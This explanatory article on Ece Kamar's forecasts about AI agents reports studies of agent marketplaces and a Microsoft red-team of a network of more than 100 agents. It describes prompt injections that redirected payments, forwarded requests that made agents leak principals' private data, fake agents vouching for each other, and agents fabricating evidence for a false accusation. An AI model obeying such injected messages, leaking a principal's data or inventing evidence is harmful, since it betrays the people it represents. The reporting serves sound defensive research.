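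Kamar's forecast about memory and learning is the hardest to judge. She expected advances in both to start closing the gap between agents and people during 2025. The gap did close on GAIA and WebArena, but not necessarily because agents remembered earlier tasks. Oyamada and colleagues got their WebArena result without giving the agent any knowledge of how a particular user worked.

They tested that knowledge separately on routine office tasks, where it raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points from about 51%. On orders from a company catalogue, the success rate rose from about 75% to 99% once the agent could look up 48 saved procedures. Those procedures came from successful agent runs, whereas records of real people at work would include more mistakes and detours. Still, this is close to what Kamar meant by an agent doing a job better the second time. In most benchmarks, agents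 start each task without any experience from earlier ones, so the results can't show whether she was right.

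## What happens when agents deal with one another?

The orchestrators in Kamar's lab coordinate agents that all work for the same person. Kamar also expects people's agents to deal with agents that work for somebody else. In the WorkLab interview with Microsoft, she imagined her own agent working with another person's, each with a lot of information about the person it represents. She described a "society" of agents representing people and organisations, and expected it to solve problems at a scale and speed that people alone never could.

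In December 2024, Kamar told Tech Brew that marketplaces of agents might already be starting to emerge. She also listed problems that computer scientists still had to solve, including authenticity, validation, and how agents share information across boundaries of trust. She didn't go into detail, but a used-car sale shows what each could involve. The seller's agent has to check that the other agent represents a buyer (authenticity) and that the buyer has the money (validation). It also has to keep the seller's lowest acceptable price private. Even a capable agent can fail at any of these if the other side tries to deceive it.

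### A market run by agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which every customer and every business had its own agent. Kamar gave feedback on the paper but is not an author. The businesses were fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants, and the larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. Customers' agents could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. They had to ask businesses whether they could meet the request and at what price.

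The researchers scored each purchase by how much better off it left the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

They set the value at twice the average price of the items. Fit was 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. If a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20, and a customer who gets it for $9 gains $11. If the restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the customer loses $9. The sum of these gains and losses, which economists call consumer welfare, measures how well the market served its customers.

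When each customer's agent started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. So agents can find out what they need from one another when both sides are honest. They did worse with a keyword search, but the leading commercial models still beat a shopper who knew every price but nothing about the extras. Qwen3-14B, an open model, did badly in both cases, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

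More choice also made the results worse. In the larger restaurant market, when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the 100 restaurants. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the researchers found that contacting more businesses was not associated with better choices.

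The trouble probably arose partly because the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5.

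Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent that pays immediately can't compare them. If most customers' agents behave this way, a business will gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. A market could counter this by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together.

### Dishonest businesses

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini had some trouble with the stronger injection in the restaurant market. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business.

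A model could resist fraud and still shop poorly, as Sonnet 4.5 did in some tests, where it was among the models that always took the first offer. The results complicate Kamar's case for small models trained for one job. A small model that handles bookings well may still need to learn to deal with liars, as will almost any other model that works in a market.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Kamar co-wrote, found that even a leading model could fall for tricks that people would laugh at. The researchers reduced the market to one seller with ten coffee beans and one buyer with $30. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so both gained at any price in between, but a seller who accepted $3 was worse off than with no sale.

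They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles as prompts to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics, one of which was to cite an imaginary treaty on coffee prices. GPT-5.1 played both buyer and seller in 1,000 negotiations without these tactics, and both gained every time. When the buyer used the tactics, the seller sometimes sold at a loss.

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that this result occurs because safety training mainly covers manipulation that works on people, and human testers look for the same kind. They also write that the tactics "consistently compromised" leading models, which is a stronger claim than their finding that some of GPT-5.1's negotiations ended in a loss.

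### Attacks on a network of agents

A bad purchase harms one customer, but agents that talk to many others can spread a problem among them. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which lists Kamar among 17 researchers, describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a person and ran on a version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted on a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and transferred money, and they had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

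The researchers identified four risks that tests of a single agent would miss. They called the first propagation. An attacker sent one agent a message asking it to reveal its principal's private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached a limit on their actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' principals. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account gives six.

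The second risk was amplification, in which other agents make a false claim look credible. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting an accusation against another and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some with invented evidence, though the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. An agent that correctly called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes, which counted against it because the platform used these votes to decide which agents to trust.

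Trust capture involved two of the problems Kamar had raised, authenticity and validation. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names and had each one vouch for the others. When an agent tried to check their story, it ended up asking another of the attacker's agents. Many agents then disclosed private information, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Others refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". The agents that complied had looked for confirmation but had not made sure that their sources were independent.

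The last risk, invisibility, concerned Kamar's boundaries of trust. The attacker asked one agent to befriend another and report what it learned. The first agent rewrote the request in its own words, and over five messages the target disclosed its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. If the target's principal had read every message their agent received, the messages would have seemed to come from a helpful colleague. With a longer chain of agents, no single principal would see both ends.

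This is a problem for what Kamar calls informed trust, because a person can follow everything their own agent does and still not know who is behind a request.

### Agents that became more resistant

A few agents began to defend themselves and others. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's data, but it gradually started posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

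Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign of defence. It gives no success rates before and after the post, and it had no matching network without the post for comparison. The agents may have changed for other reasons, such as their own experience of the attacks. The privacy principles also spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents repeated, so an attacker could try to spread a harmful norm the same way.

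### How much the attacks prove

The attacks show what can happen, but not how often. In one test, all six agents passed on the message, but a single test of six agents is far too small to establish a failure rate. The researchers were also looking for failures and had less reason to write up attacks that didn't work. Every agent ran on an OpenAI model, so they may have shared weaknesses that agents in a more varied network would not.

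### Which safeguards might work

Microsoft Research proposes that platform operators limit how many times agents can pass a message on and how fast they can send messages, and quarantine anything that seems to be spreading. Operators would also record which agent told what to whom, and check that agents vouching for each other are independent. The agents would require a reason before acting and would not accept a claim just because many others repeat it. Developers would train the models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to refuse requests that conflict with their principal's intent. People would have a reliable way to intervene throughout.

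The researchers did not test these proposals as remedies. The platform's existing simple controls had mixed results. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts and lost access to some tools if their reputation fell, but the false accusation still spread. The limit on actions stopped the circulating message, but only after all six agents had leaked data.

Each proposal would probably stop some attacks and miss others. If agents could forward a message only three times, some of the six would have been safe, but the medical data would still have leaked because that attack needed only one go-between. Checking who owned the three official-sounding agents could have exposed them, but it would not help against an attacker who manipulates agents belonging to real people, as happened with the accusation. Records would help investigators trace a leak, but they would have to show which message led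 to which, because the go-between reworded its request and a search for copied text would find nothing.

Training agents to distrust each other also makes them less useful. An agent that refuses every unfamiliar request is safe from most of these attacks, but it can't do much in the society Kamar describes.

Agents act so quickly that people have difficulty intervening. A principal who checks their agent at the end of the day will discover the leak hours too late, so automatic limits have to take effect first and give people time to decide what to do. The platform's operator can also spot an attack more easily than any one principal, because the operator can see messages between all the agents. In Kamar's examples the user controls an agent, but in a network the user will also depend on the operator.

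Microsoft has started adding some of these controls to its products. In October, Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, described features that rate each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene. These let people act once they know which agent is the problem, but a risk rating for each agent could miss a go-between whose messages all look helpful.

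### Kamar and public policy

A company can set rules for agents on its own platform, but an open market would include agents from many companies. In an article published by Microsoft, researchers working on such markets said governments and regulators should help govern them, alongside technology companies, standards bodies and businesses. One of the researchers, David Rothschild, who also worked on Magentic Marketplace, acknowledged that a closed space with tightly constrained agents would bring some safety and control, but thought a more open future was worth fighting for. The red-teaming study shows a risk of openness, since the attacker needed only the standard registration to create three fake officials.

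Kamar has no known public position on this question or on any particular law or regulation. *Ece Kamar*, her contributor page on the law and national security site Lawfare, has a one-sentence biography and lists no articles or podcast episodes. No Lawfare piece by her is known.

She has said that people should stay accountable for what AI systems do on their behalf, but that principle is hard to apply to the false accusation. The person whose agent posted it had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. Someone would still have to decide whether that person, the platform or the model's developer should be held responsible for the harm.
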